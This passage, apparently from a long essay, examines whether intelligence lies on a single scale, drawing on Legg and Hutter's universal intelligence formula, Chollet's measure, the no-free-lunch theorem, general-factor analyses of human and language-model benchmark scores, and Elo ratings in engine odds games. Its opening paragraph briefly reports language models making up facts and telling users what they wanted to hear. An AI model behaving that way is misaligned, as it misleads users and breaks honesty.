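Chilson and Schwitzgebel take part of their view of AI from the philosopher Susan Schneider. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024), she calls language models "savant systems" because they combine extreme abilities with deficits that normal adults do not have. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored in the 99th percentile on the verbal part of the SAT, an American college admissions test, yet such models made up facts and told users what they wanted to hear. Schneider groups savant and superintelligent systems under the name "hyperintelligence".

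Schneider doubts that AI will ever be indistinguishable from a normal human at mental tasks, a stage she calls "strict AGI" and that many people expect to come before superintelligence. Language models already write and recall far faster than people, and no company would slow them down to meet that definition. Anyone waiting for a machine that behaves like a person might therefore fail to notice a more capable one.

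This is a good reason not to wait for a humanlike machine, but it does not refute the linear model. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel say, everyone who climbs a mountain passes the three-quarter mark, though not all by the same path. A machine could likewise pass the human level of overall intelligence with a very different mixture of strengths from a human's. But they deny that intelligence has a well-defined equivalent of the summit or the three-quarter mark.

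They also have reservations about the word "savant", which has been used to stereotype autistic people, and propose "familiar" and "strange" intelligence instead. An intelligence is familiar to the extent that it resembles that of the people judging it, in what it does or how it does it. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's. AI is stranger than both, because it did not evolve and has none of the needs that all animals share. Strangeness depends on the observer and implies nothing about rank.

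If AI is strange, people should expect even a very capable system to fail sometimes at things that look easy. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is image recognition. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that nobody notices, yet a program that had labelled it correctly will then get it wrong. Critics such as Gary Marcus have treated these errors as proof that the programs' apparent grasp of concepts is superficial. But a 2019 experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see. People also fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that one bizarre mistake does not show that an AI system lacks it either.

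They are right about that, but they overstate what the linear model implies. They suggest that if intelligence had one dimension, a single egregious mistake would put a system far below humans. Believers in a single scale need not accept this. They know that clever people make silly mistakes, so they measure intelligence over many questions.

A run of failures is more informative than a single one. Deep Blue could do nothing outside chess, so Davis's questions about bishops and checkmate were a fair sample of what it lacked. The kind of failure matters too. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, repeatedly made mistakes with chess endgame positions. Although it was an excellent programmer and had already loaded chess software that could have checked whether its positions were valid, it did not change its approach. The paper acknowledges that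 a later model may not have this fault. It argues more broadly that people predict what a machine can do from what a person with the same skills could do, and that these predictions are often badly wrong.

Language models do better than the average person on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that this establishes human-level general intelligence. People who are good at such puzzles may also have wider abilities, but that doesn't show that the same is true of machines. Simon made the same kind of inference when he took chess to be the core of human intellect. Deep Blue then beat Kasparov without having those wider abilities.

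Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that if intelligence matters morally in itself, an AI might deserve consideration for a form of intelligence that people hardly recognise. If intelligence matters only as a sign of something else, such as the capacity to feel, it may be a poor sign in a machine, which could have one without the other.

### One formula for every agent

The most ambitious attempt at a single scale tries to avoid choosing a list of tasks. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They surveyed psychologists' definitions of intelligence and boiled them down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Then they took the widest range they could define, which is every environment that a computer could simulate, and wrote:

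Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π,μ)

Here π (pi) is the agent, which can be any rule that picks the next action based on everything that has happened so far. μ (mu) is an environment, which returns an observation and a reward after each action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and it earns a reward if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. V(π,μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. Σ means adding up these values over all the environments, and the total, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

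The remaining term, 2^(−K(μ)), is the weight of each environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen general-purpose computer. Legg and Hutter call this computer the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long random string has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a complexity of 10 bits gives a weight of 1/1,024, and 20 bits gives about a millionth.

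Simple environments count for more partly because equal weights on infinitely many environments can't add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter also want to reward agents for preferring simple explanations, as intelligence tests do. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula also fits these numbers and gives 58, but an examiner would mark that wrong.

Deep Blue does very badly by this measure. Chess has a fairly small weight, and Deep Blue earns little reward anywhere else. A trivial program that records which actions have brought reward, and usually repeats the best of them, scores higher because it can learn a little in almost any environment. Legg and Hutter remark that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. They are less sure how humans would score in general.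 Much of the brain processes information from human sense organs, so some learning algorithms might score only a little lower than humans.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can work out K in every case, but testers can get around this by sampling. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes a more serious criticism, that nearly the whole score comes from environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. An agent that was brilliant only in complex environments would therefore get a very low score.

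The deepest problem is the choice of reference machine. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and a task that takes hundreds of bits on one machine might be a single built-in instruction on another. Switching machines changes every K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them. This is usually harmless when measuring complexity, but in Legg and Hutter's formula the bits are in the exponent, so a shift of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million.

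Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that changing the reference machine can take an agent from the highest score to nearly the lowest. Their example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that nobody could build. It has the highest possible Υ on its own reference machine. Suppose AIXI's first action is to move left. Now define an environment in which moving left first means no reward ever again, and any other first move brings full reward for ever. Some other reference machine gives this environment 99 percent of the weight. On that machine AIXI scores at most 0.01, and every agent that starts with a different move scores at least 0.99. By a similar construction, Leike and Hutter can bring any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, as close to the top as they like.

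Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that the order of agents can change with the machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. Legg and Joel Veness later tested this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), using random programs in a very small programming language as environments. The agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher, and minor changes to the language made no qualitative difference. This is reassuring, but they tried only one basic machine and variations on it.

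Leike and Hutter call their troublesome reference machines unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. We could require a short translation to some accepted machine, but then we would have to choose the accepted machine. Υ therefore gives a separate total order for each reference machine, which is the mathematical form of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint about Model X and Model Y. However, the proof concerns the worst cases, and it does not show that two simple and sensible machines would rank, say, a person and a mouse differently.

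### Skill or the speed of learning it

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks that adding up performance is the wrong way to measure intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, taking into account what it knew to begin with, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from anything it was prepared for. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) quotes his distinction between intelligence, "which is a process", and the skill that process produces.

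Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same strength at chess, one after a thousand practice games and the other after ten million. They are equally skilled, but on Chollet's view the first is more intelligent. On the same view, Deep Blue's chess doesn't count as evidence of intelligence, because its programmers supplied the skill. Under Legg and Hutter's measure, however, an agent can score well without learning anything. Leike and Hutter note that an agent can score close to AIXI just by looking up AIXI's actions in a stored table, provided the table covers enough steps that later rewards hardly matter.

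Chollet's measure also requires somebody to choose the tasks and to choose which of the several resources used in learning to count. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the latest in a series of tests that grew out of Chollet's work, lists data, time, computing power and risk as such resources. It then counts only the actions a system takes to solve an unfamiliar environment on first contact, and compares this number with the human figure. The paper calls this decision "opinionated". A system that thought for a week before each action could do very well on this test, but would do badly if the testers counted computing power.

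*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) further objects that tests of this kind may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. It also observes that a system can outdo an educated adult on tasks that need a lot of knowledge while scoring near the bottom on new kinds of reasoning. If so, Chollet has separated two dimensions of intelligence, what a system can do and how fast it learns, rather than found a single one, and the two may rank the same systems differently.

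### No free lunch

Kelly also argues that every design involves trade-offs. A Swiss army knife does many things, none of them very well, and he thinks a mind that did everything would likewise lose to specialists. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, apply similar reasoning to people. They say Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only for a human, since it is not very hard to write a program that plays much better. Humans seem general to themselves, they argue, because they cannot see what they are unable to do.

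Goldfeder and colleagues support this with the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) summarises the theorem's several versions as showing that no algorithm performs better than any other when performance is averaged uniformly over all possible problems of a particular type.

A small example shows why. Suppose a program sees the first three digits of each of the sixteen four-digit binary sequences and guesses the fourth. Each opening, such as 000, occurs in exactly two sequences, one ending in 0 and one ending in 1, so whatever the program guesses after 000, it will be right once and wrong once. The same is true of the other seven openings, so every program, however clever, gets exactly eight of the sixteen right, the same score as always guessing 0.

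The theorem depends on the uniform average, which treats every possible sequence as equally likely. If every sequence were equally likely, learning from the past would be no help in predicting the future. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls this assumption absurd for real situations, because the world is full of structure. If rain tends to follow rain, a program that repeats the last digit will forecast the weather better than one that reverses it. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor* proves that some algorithms do better than others on average once simpler problems count for more, as they do in Legg and Hutter's formula, although no real computer could run the ideal algorithms it considers.

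Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real problems mostly produce data of low complexity and that neural networks have a built-in bias toward such data. They found that networks designed for images could also compress data from seemingly unrelated fields. One kind of learner can therefore do well at many different tasks, because the data in those tasks share this simplicity.

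The theorem also shows that if every conceivable problem of a given type counts equally, all contestants tie, and a person does no better than a coin toss. Equal weights are therefore not a neutral way to settle the dispute over scales, because anyone who thinks people solve problems better than coin tosses do already gives some problems more weight than others.

Yann LeCun, one of Goldfeder's co-authors, argued publicly about this with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said that human generality is an illusion and that people "suck" at chess. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but said a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory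 and data. He also found it more remarkable that people had invented chess than that they play it imperfectly. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that, with real limits on time and memory, humans can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. That is true, but it would also be true of any machine, and it does not affect whether a machine could be better than people at the problems people can handle.

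The writer Erik Hoel tried to save the trade-off argument without relying on the theorem. In a 2017 essay, now on The Intrinsic Perspective, he accepts that the theorem covers all possible problems regardless of how likely they are, and appeals to evolution instead. An organism fitter than all others in every environment would have to be hardier than a tardigrade, multiply faster than bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Hoel argues that no such organism could exist, and he believes the same is true of a mind that plays perfect Go, tells funny stories, bluffs at poker and plans world domination.

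A reader's comment below the essay answers this well. Trade-offs do not stop humans from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. They become unavoidable only near the limit of what is possible, and humans may be a long way from it. Hoel's creature also has to beat the best specialist at everything, which is much harder than beating humans. In the table, the all-round system loses to the engine at chess but still dominates the human, and it could use the engine for chess moves. Hoel has since conceded that single systems now do well at many tasks without switching between separate modules, though he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

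### Does "smarter than humans" mean anything?

The computer scientist Edward Felten answered Kelly soon after the essay appeared, in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Felten accepts that intelligence may have many dimensions but denies that this makes "smarter than humans" meaningless. His example is centre field in baseball, which takes several skills, including running, throwing, and hitting with both accuracy and power. Every major-league centre fielder is better than Felten at all of them, so each is plainly the better centre fielder. He writes that machines could surpass people in the same way, overtaking them in one dimension after another rather than all at once.

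This relation holds between the all-round system and the human, which refutes Kelly's inference. With many dimensions, some comparisons are impossible without weights, but others are still clear.

One of Felten's readers objected that everybody knows the component skills of a centre fielder, whereas nobody has such a list for intelligence. A proof by Leike and Hutter supports the objection: if the list includes every computable environment, no agent dominates any other. Wherever two agents first act differently, one can define an environment that rewards the first agent's choice fully for ever and gives nothing for any other choice. The same can be done for the second agent, so each outperforms the other in some environment. One agent can dominate another only on a more limited list of tasks.

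But this helps Kelly very little. On the unlimited list, a person does not dominate an agent that does nothing. If that made it meaningless to call a machine smarter than humans, it would also be meaningless to call a human smarter than a cockroach, or one person smarter than another. Kelly does not really believe such comparisons are meaningless. His essay opens by calling Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and others some of the smartest people alive, and later lists kinds of minds that would be superior to ours in some way.

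A more defensible version of his claim is that "smarter than humans" is incomplete unless someone specifies the tasks. If the machine is better at every task listed, the phrase has a clear meaning and may well be true. If it is better at most and worse at a few, the overall verdict depends on how the tasks are weighted, but the separate comparisons are still facts. An accountant who loses work to a program that is better at accounting is not helped by the program's failure at unrelated tasks.

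Kelly also predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better". He points out that after two centuries of industry, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task. He may be right, but his prediction does not follow from the number of dimensions alone. If a machine had an even chance of beating people at each task, independently of the rest, its chance of winning at all three tasks in the table would be one in eight. For a list of twenty tasks, it would be about one in a million. But if abilities tend to rise together, as people's scores on different tests do, winning at everything is far more likely.

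## Do test scores of people and AI models fall on one scale?

In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even if the tests look unrelated. Psychologists have measured this tendency ever since, usually with a correlation, which is 0 if two sets of scores have no tendency to go together and 1 if they rise in a perfect line. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), put the average correlation between people's scores on different tests at 0.45 to 0.50.

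### The general factor in people

Suppose that a large group of people takes four tests, and their scores correlate as in this invented table.

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Memory | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

Factor analysis looks for a few unseen quantities that could produce such a table. The simplest version assumes that the tests have only one such quantity in common, the general factor, which psychologists call g. Each test's loading is its correlation with g, and the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Here, loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for puzzles and 0.5 for memory reproduce the whole table. For example, the correlation between vocabulary and arithmetic is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

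An analyst can work out the loadings from the correlations. For vocabulary, the analyst multiplies its correlations with arithmetic and puzzles, then divides by the correlation between those two. This gives 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, which is the square of the loading, so the loading is 0.8. The square of a loading is the share of the differences in that test's scores (the variance) that the factor accounts for. In this example the shares are 64, 49, 36 and 25 percent, or about 44 percent on average. Ilić and Gignac give 40 to 50 percent as the usual figure for people.

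A single factor doesn't fit every table of positive correlations. If puzzles and memory correlated at 0.60 instead of 0.30, no set of four loadings would reproduce the table. The analyst would need a second factor for whatever those two tests share.

Many analysts use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variance as possible. This sum, the first component, usually accounts for a larger share of the variance than the factor does, because it also includes some of the variance peculiar to each test. For the table above, the first component accounts for 57 percent and the factor for 44 percent. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not directly comparable.

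Even with a general factor this strong, many pairs of people have no clear ranking. If the scores follow bell curves and two people are chosen at random, the one who is better at vocabulary will also be better at arithmetic about 69 percent of the time. One person will do better on all four tests in about 35 percent of pairs, compared with 12.5 percent if the tests were unrelated.

### Why do the scores correlate?

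Spearman thought the tests all drew on a single "mental energy". Later psychologists suggested a more specific common cause, such as how fast or efficiently a brain works. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes this proposed cause, psychological g, from psychometric g, the pattern in the scores. Almost nobody disputes the pattern, but whether a real capacity produces it is controversial.

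In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the pattern could arise without any such capacity. For example, a mind might have 10,000 small, independent elements, such as bits of knowledge and simple skills, with each test using a random selection of them. If vocabulary uses 6,400 elements and arithmetic uses 4,900, they share 3,136 on average. If each score is the sum of the elements the test uses, the correlation is the number of shared elements divided by the square root of 6,400 × 4,900, or 0.56. If puzzles use 3,600 elements and memory uses 2,500, the other correlations also match the table exactly, even though no element is general or affects any other.

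The forum post *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ* gives the example of the SAT, whose mathematics and verbal scores correlate at 0.72. Both sections ask their questions in words, so some of the correlation may come from that overlap rather than from a broad underlying intelligence.

According to a more recent theory, mutualism, abilities strengthen each other as a child develops. A child who reads well learns more arithmetic from a textbook, and one with a good memory picks up more vocabulary. Abilities that were unrelated at first would be correlated by adulthood.

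These theories can all produce the same table, so the correlations alone can't show which is right. Krakauer notes that g predicts school results, job performance and health, and that general factors taken from different sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95. These findings show that g is a useful and stable summary, but they don't show which theory is right either. Thomson's theory also predicts that the general factors from large sets of tests will agree, because each set would sample most of the same elements. Studies that follow children over time, or train one ability and then test the others, can provide more evidence about causes.

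Ranking people by g can be useful whichever theory is correct, but predictions about machines depend on the theory. If one capacity produces all the others, a machine that acquires it should become good at everything. If Thomson was right, a machine might have the elements that one test needs and lack most of the rest.

### Chess skill and intelligence tests

Chess skill is only weakly related to scores on intelligence tests, though Simon's view that chess is the core of human intellect implies that chess players should do very well on them. In 2016 the psychologist Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues combined earlier studies and found an average correlation of about 0.24 between chess skill and tests of reasoning, knowledge, short-term memory and mental speed, well below the usual correlation between two mental tests. A test score therefore accounts for about 6 percent of the differences in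 chess skill, and the better of two randomly chosen players has the higher score about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

The true link may be somewhat stronger, because serious chess players may differ less in ability than the public does, and a narrow range of ability lowers a correlation. Even so, we can't infer much about a person's other abilities from their chess rating, and the same inference failed for Deep Blue.

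### The same analysis for language models

Researchers can run the same kind of study on AI models, with models in place of people and benchmarks (standard sets of scored tasks) in place of tests. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 language models from a public website, but many were near-copies of each other, so they cut the sample to 591. They chose 12 tests meant to match human abilities such as reasoning and specialist knowledge. Every test correlated positively with every other, at 0.73 on average. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reports that Ilić and Gignac's general factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the variance.

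More recent models show the same pattern. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed 156 language models on 10 benchmarks covering science, mathematics, programming, following instructions and using tools. They compared the data with random numbers to decide how many factors to keep. Only one factor explained more variance than chance would produce, and it accounted for 75 percent of the total. Loadings on this factor ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, which contains very hard expert questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions.

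With a factor this strong, one AI model often beats another on every benchmark. If scores followed bell curves and fit the one-factor model with those loadings, this would happen on all ten benchmarks in about 40% of randomly chosen pairs. If the benchmarks were unrelated, it would happen in about 0.2% of pairs.

The two-in-five figure depends on the mixture of models. A sample that contains both very weak and very strong models will produce high correlations, just as a sample of children of all ages would. In Krakauer's analysis of 19 models on five benchmarks, the first principal component accounted for 90 percent of the variance, but 77 percent after he removed the general improvement of models over time. That is still a strong general pattern, and it means that a model that is better than expected for its release date on one benchmark is usually better than expected on the others.

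### One number for each model

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use this pattern to put models and benchmarks on a single scale. They model the score of model m on benchmark b as:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α controls how quickly scores rise with capability. The S-shaped curve σ (sigma) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent, with 50 percent where C equals D. A computer finds the values that best match 1,324 actual scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they share no benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on.

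On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023 has a capability of 1.60 and its GPT-5 of 2025 has 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, GPT-4 would score 17 percent and GPT-5 would score 93 percent. The zero point and the size of the units are conventions, so only differences in capability can be compared, and it makes no sense to say that GPT-5 is 1.66 times as capable as GPT-4.

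The number helps predict things that were not used to calculate it. It closely tracks the length of the tasks an AI model can complete, measured by how long they take people (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Single benchmarks track this less closely, with a median R² of 0.62.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that capability isn't really a single number. Their predictions fail where companies have specialised. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability number predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

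Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the models hadn't changed. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint about a scale for all minds therefore applies here too. People choose the weights when they decide which benchmarks to build and include, even though the formula doesn't require them to choose any.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), the analyst Greg Burnham found that a general component accounted for about half the variance in models' benchmark scores. A second component favoured models that were good at using a computer to carry out tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. This second component is only borderline significant, but it fits what people generally say about Anthropic's priorities.

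Burnham's first component is much weaker than Krakauer's, although both come from the same method. The choice of tests probably explains much of the difference. Krakauer's five benchmarks consist of questions and short problems in text, while Burnham's collection also includes video, computer use and a factory-building game.

### What is behind the general factor in AI?

Burnham describes two ways the first component could arise. In a "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and need separate work, but developers improve them all at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, just as Spearman's and Thomson's theories produce the same table.

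In *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026) suggest something closer to the deep explanation. They suspect that skill at predicting the next word of internet text, which all large language models learn first, outweighs whatever later training adds. The Claude component points the other way, as Burnham says, because a company's focus on programming did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Heavy spending on specialised training data also points the other way, since it would be hard to explain if one ability improved everything. But neither observation is strong evidence, because training can transfer to other tasks without transferring equally to all of them.

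Kearns argues that the general factor is largely a proxy for a model's size, measured by its number of parameters, the values set during training. In an analysis of 4,395 models on 19 tasks, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the variance the tasks shared, and larger models scored higher on it. When Kearns added size to the analysis and allowed for the way scores flatten out near the top and bottom of a test, two factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41 and 36 percent.

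Size explains part of the general factor in AI models, but much of it remains, so Kearns's results don't support the thesis's conclusion that the factor is illusory. The dominant factor still split into nearly the same shares when Kearns allowed for the flattening but left out size. Removing the effect of size from each task lowered the average correlation only from 0.64 to 0.48, about the level found between people's test scores.

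Kearns's better point is that a benchmark's name may not describe what it measures. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Two mathematics tests should correlate more with each other than with a geography test. If all three correlate equally, the mathematics tests may only measure how good a model is at benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. The categories therefore capture some real differences, but a high mathematics score mostly reflects how good a model is overall, and only secondarily its particular ability in mathematics.

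Another objection is that a benchmark score combines a model's capacity with its exposure to the material in training. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, point out that nobody calls an adult unintelligent for failing questions on a subject they have never come across. Outsiders cannot separate capacity from exposure because companies don't publish their training data. Differences in exposure could also inflate the general factor, since a larger training set will include more of the material in every test. The distinction matters less to someone who only wants to know what a model can do, provided the model can also do tasks that are not in its training data.

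### Is the general factor getting weaker?

Krakauer collected the scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks, from February 2019 to December 2025, to test whether the general component changes over time. On four benchmarks, the general component's share fell from 92 percent among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 percent among those released from September 2024 on. He attributes this to specialisation. In the earlier period, companies all trained larger models on more text, and all abilities improved together. Later, companies diverged, building models that reason at length before answering, models tuned for programming, and models that use tools such as a calculator or a web search.

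The 64 percent comes from only four models, too few for a significance test. In a safer comparison, with five benchmarks and seven models in each period, the share falls from 92 percent in the first period to 77 percent in the middle of 2024. Seven models are still very few, and specialisation may not be the only cause of the fall. As models approach full marks on a test, the differences between them become small and partly accidental, which lowers correlations even without specialisation.

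Krakauer also reports trade-offs between abilities. After he removed the general component, seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks were negative, and the average was −0.24. He takes this to show that gains in one ability come at the expense of another. But the calculation forces the average to be negative. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the component, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average score, which means that results above the average on some tests must be balanced by results below it on others. With five tests, this alone gives an average correlation of about −0.25. The individual correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and simple arithmetic problems correlated with programming (0.53), so these may be real groups of abilities.

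Krakauer concludes that AI is spreading into more dimensions rather than converging on one general ability, and he would rather researchers describe those dimensions than talk about general intelligence. He also thinks it is becoming pointless to test models without their tools, which he compares to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write. Haznitrama and colleagues still found a single factor with many more models and mostly newer benchmarks, so any spreading has been limited.

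A decline in the general factor would not mean that machines were becoming less capable, because the factor describes how models differ from each other, not how good they are. Between Krakauer's two groups of seven, the average score rose from 59 to 80 percent while the general component's share fell. Conversely, a set of weak programs would have a strong general factor if some were consistently better than others.

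### Putting people and machines on the same scale

People's scores fall roughly on one scale, and so do those of language models, but the two scales may differ. If they were the same, tasks that are hard for people should generally be hard for machines too. Haznitrama and colleagues tested this by giving 11 people and ten AI models versions of two psychological tests, searching boxes for hidden tokens and sorting cards by a rule that keeps changing. People largely agreed about which versions were hard, with a median rank correlation of 0.79 between pairs of people. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched people about as well as people matched each other. For the other eight models the correlation was near zero or negative, so the versions that were harder for people were not generally harder for those models, and in some cases tended to be easier.

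The study also used puzzles in which the solver completes a grid of patterns. When the grids were pictures, people got 81 percent right and GPT-5 got 28 percent. When they were letters and symbols, people got 43 percent right and GPT-5 got 54 percent. Both versions were meant to measure the same kind of reasoning, but who scored higher depended on the format. Different groups of people took the two versions, and only nine people took the text version, but the gap on pictures is far too large to be due to chance.

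The picture puzzles did not fit the general factor in AI either. Models' scores on them had almost no correlation (0.09) with their averages on ordinary benchmarks, and Qwen3-VL, an openly available Chinese model, got 49 percent, well ahead of GPT-5. Burnham had proposed checking the general component against an unusual test of this kind. One test of ten models from 2025 is not conclusive, and later models may do much better with pictures. But the result shows that a factor derived from ten benchmarks does not necessarily extend to another.

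A high score on a test designed to measure intelligence also doesn't guarantee good work elsewhere. Dhar and colleagues compared models' scores on the ARC-AGI puzzle tests with people's ratings of the same models' answers and with results on tasks such as extracting names from a text. The models that did best on the puzzles were often not the best on the other measures. One possible response is to give each model a profile instead of a single number. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* does this by rating what tasks demand on 18 scales and then working out how much of each demand a model can meet.

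The general factor also depends on which systems people choose to build and compare. If ten programs each did perfectly on a different one of ten tests and failed the other nine, every pair of tests would have a correlation of −0.11, and there would be no general factor. AI looked more like this when its best-known successes were programs such as Deep Blue and AlphaGo. Language models produce a general factor because they are similar systems that companies train to do many things.

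No single number on the scale that Ho and colleagues built would describe a chess engine well. If chess were one of the benchmarks, a capability number high enough to explain the engine's play would also predict excellent scores in science and programming, where it can't answer a single question. The formula would predict bad chess if the number were low enough to explain those failures.

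## How far ahead are machines at chess and Go, and does one rating capture it?

Within chess itself, one number has worked well for decades. The physicist Arpad Elo devised the rating system that FIDE, the international chess federation, uses for its players. If player A has the rating Ra and player B has Rb, A's expected score in a game between them is:

E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Players with equal ratings can each expect to score 0.5 per game. A player 200 points ahead can expect 0.76, and one 400 points ahead can expect 0.91, ten times the opponent's score. Each further 400 points multiplies the ratio between their scores by ten. Players gain rating points when they score more than the formula predicts and lose them when they score less.

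Magnus Carlsen is rated about 2,840, and the best engines are rated about 3,600 on engine rating lists. At those ratings, Carlsen's expected score against them would be 1/(1 + 10^1.9), or about 1.2 percent. In a hundred games he would score roughly one point, perhaps from two draws.

Engines earn their ratings against other engines, and people earn theirs against people. The rating formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 300 points to every engine's rating wouldn't change any prediction about games between engines. Only games between people and engines can show how far apart the two sets of ratings are, and few strong players play engines on equal terms.

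A rating depends heavily on the pool of players it is based on. Leela is a free engine that volunteers built on the ideas behind AlphaZero. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) uses games against masters to estimate the strength of one heavily handicapped version at about 2,582 on FIDE's scale for blitz (games of a few minutes), 2,860 on the website Lichess's scale and 3,036 on Chess.com's.

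The formula can also convert a match result into a rating gap. If a player takes a share S of the points, the implied gap is 400 × log10(S/(1 − S)). Taking three-quarters of the points, for example, implies a rating lead of about 190.

### Games at odds

If an engine wins every game of a match, the result shows only that the gap is large. An odds game, in which the engine starts without one of its pieces, is more informative because the human has a real chance.

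In May 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, played 16 blitz games against a version of Leela tuned to play without a knight. He had three minutes a game plus two seconds a move. The engine won 14–2 (The Spectator, *Man and machine*, 2025). According to Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds games on his home computers, Nakamura won the first game, drew two and lost 13. He had meant to play only three games but kept going in the hope of a second win (quoted in Guier, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, 2025).

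A score of 14–2 implies a gap of 400 × log10(7), or about 340 points, even with the knight missing. This figure is imprecise because there were only sixteen games. One more point for Nakamura would have made it about 255, and one fewer about 470. Kaufman thinks 13–3 might have been a fairer result, because Nakamura resigned some games early to get on with the next. Other players from the world's top 50 had done worse against the same version, scoring 4 percent in 80 games.

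A larger handicap helped Nakamura less than he expected. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reported on 1 July that he had lost again, 9½–4½, with Leela starting without a rook. The time limit was the same, and the score implied a rating gap of about 130 points. Leela ran on somewhat faster hardware than in May, though Kaufman doubts that this made much difference. Nakamura had also drawn a match of even faster games in which Leela started without its queen.

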